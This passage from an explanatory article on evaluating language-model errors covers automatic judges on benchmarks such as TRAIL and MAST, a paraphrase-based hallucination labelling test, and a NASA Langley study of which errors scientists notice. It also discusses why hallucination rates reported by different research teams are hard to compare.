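Automatic judges did much worse on TRAIL. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best of the models tested in 2025, scored 11% when it had to identify both the type and the location of the errors. The traces were very long, and some exceeded a model's maximum input. Newer models may do better, but the tasks also differ. On MAST, a judge can correctly report that a run contains a verification failure without finding the step that caused it. A model that does well on MAST labels may therefore be adequate for comparing two versions of a system but little help in debugging either one.

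Judges can also disagree with one another. *MAESTRO* gave three additional models the same final responses, correct answers and definitions of failure, and the models disagreed about the detailed types. This may have been inevitable because they were not given the traces. If an agent gives a plausible answer but its run never finishes properly, the live system records a failure that a judge who reads only the answer cannot see. The judge needs the trace to identify it, just as the developer needed the log to find the outdated refund policy.

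The rewording test that Kim and colleagues use avoids some of this judgment because it follows a fixed procedure. Labels based on about ten paraphrases agree with labels based on all 30 at a kappa of about 0.8. Under different decoding settings, Llama produced identical text only 34% of the time, but its answers led to the same label 85% of the time. The procedure is therefore fairly repeatable, though these results don't show that other researchers would consider "semantic illusion" the right name for what it finds.

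### What specialists overlook

Annotators can be consistent and still miss the same errors. *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (Martin-Boyle, Humphreys and colleagues, 2026) studied which errors scientists notice when a system answers questions about their own papers. Two scientists wrote 68 questions and commented on the answers. They and a language-model developer separately described the errors in their own words. Of the 49 descriptions, 20 overlapped, 15 came only from the scientists and 14 only from the developer.

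In one case, the system described how a set of microphones was tested. The developer and the scientist both found the answer incomplete, but only the scientist noticed an error in the order of events. Another answer expanded "BVI noise" as "Boundary Value Problem", when BVI stands for blade vortex interaction, and based its explanation on that mistake. A reader from another field could easily have accepted it.

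The team combined the descriptions into a schema of 20 error patterns in seven categories. They dropped the label "misleading" because it described an effect that many kinds of error can have on a reader, rather than a type of error. An answer could still receive several labels.

Ten other scientists at NASA's Langley Research Center then tested the schema on their own papers. Each first criticised the answers freely and then went through a list of questions based on the schema. All ten noticed misinterpretations without the list. The results table shows that only one noticed invented citation details without the list and eight did with it, though the accompanying text names only five. One scientist had spotted a false citation by chance because their own name was wrong.

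The list probably helped by reminding people to check things they normally take for granted. But it always came second, so some of the improvement may have come from rereading the answers. The sample was small, and the system used Mixtral 8x7B, which is much older and weaker than today's leading models, so the results do not show how often current systems invent citations. They do suggest that asking experts for general comments is a poor way to count hallucinations. Agreement between two experts also rises when both overlook a false reference.

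The team also left system failures out of its list of categories because recognising them required knowledge of language models. A scientist can tell that an answer is wrong without being able to tell whether the search step or the model caused the error. Reliable labels may therefore need one person who knows the subject and another who can read the system's trace.

### One word for different measurements

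Kim and colleagues' audit suggests that published results about hallucination often cannot be compared, even when the labelling was careful. Only 23% of the papers distinguished detecting hallucination from estimating uncertainty, although nearly all the first authors surveyed wanted to keep the two separate.

Nineteen of the 24 surveyed authors ranked the availability of knowledge, meaning whether a model lacks a fact or has it and misapplies it, as the most important dimension of hallucination. But about 14 of the 91 audited papers concluded that a model needed outside knowledge, and about ten of those had not tested whether different wording, instructions or decoding settings would correct the error.

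Because of these differences, high agreement among one team's annotators does not make its error rates comparable with another team's. Suppose one team counts "I'm not sure, but it may be 60 days" as a hallucination and another does not. Each team's annotators could agree perfectly, with a kappa of 1, and the two teams would still report different hallucination rates for the same assistant.
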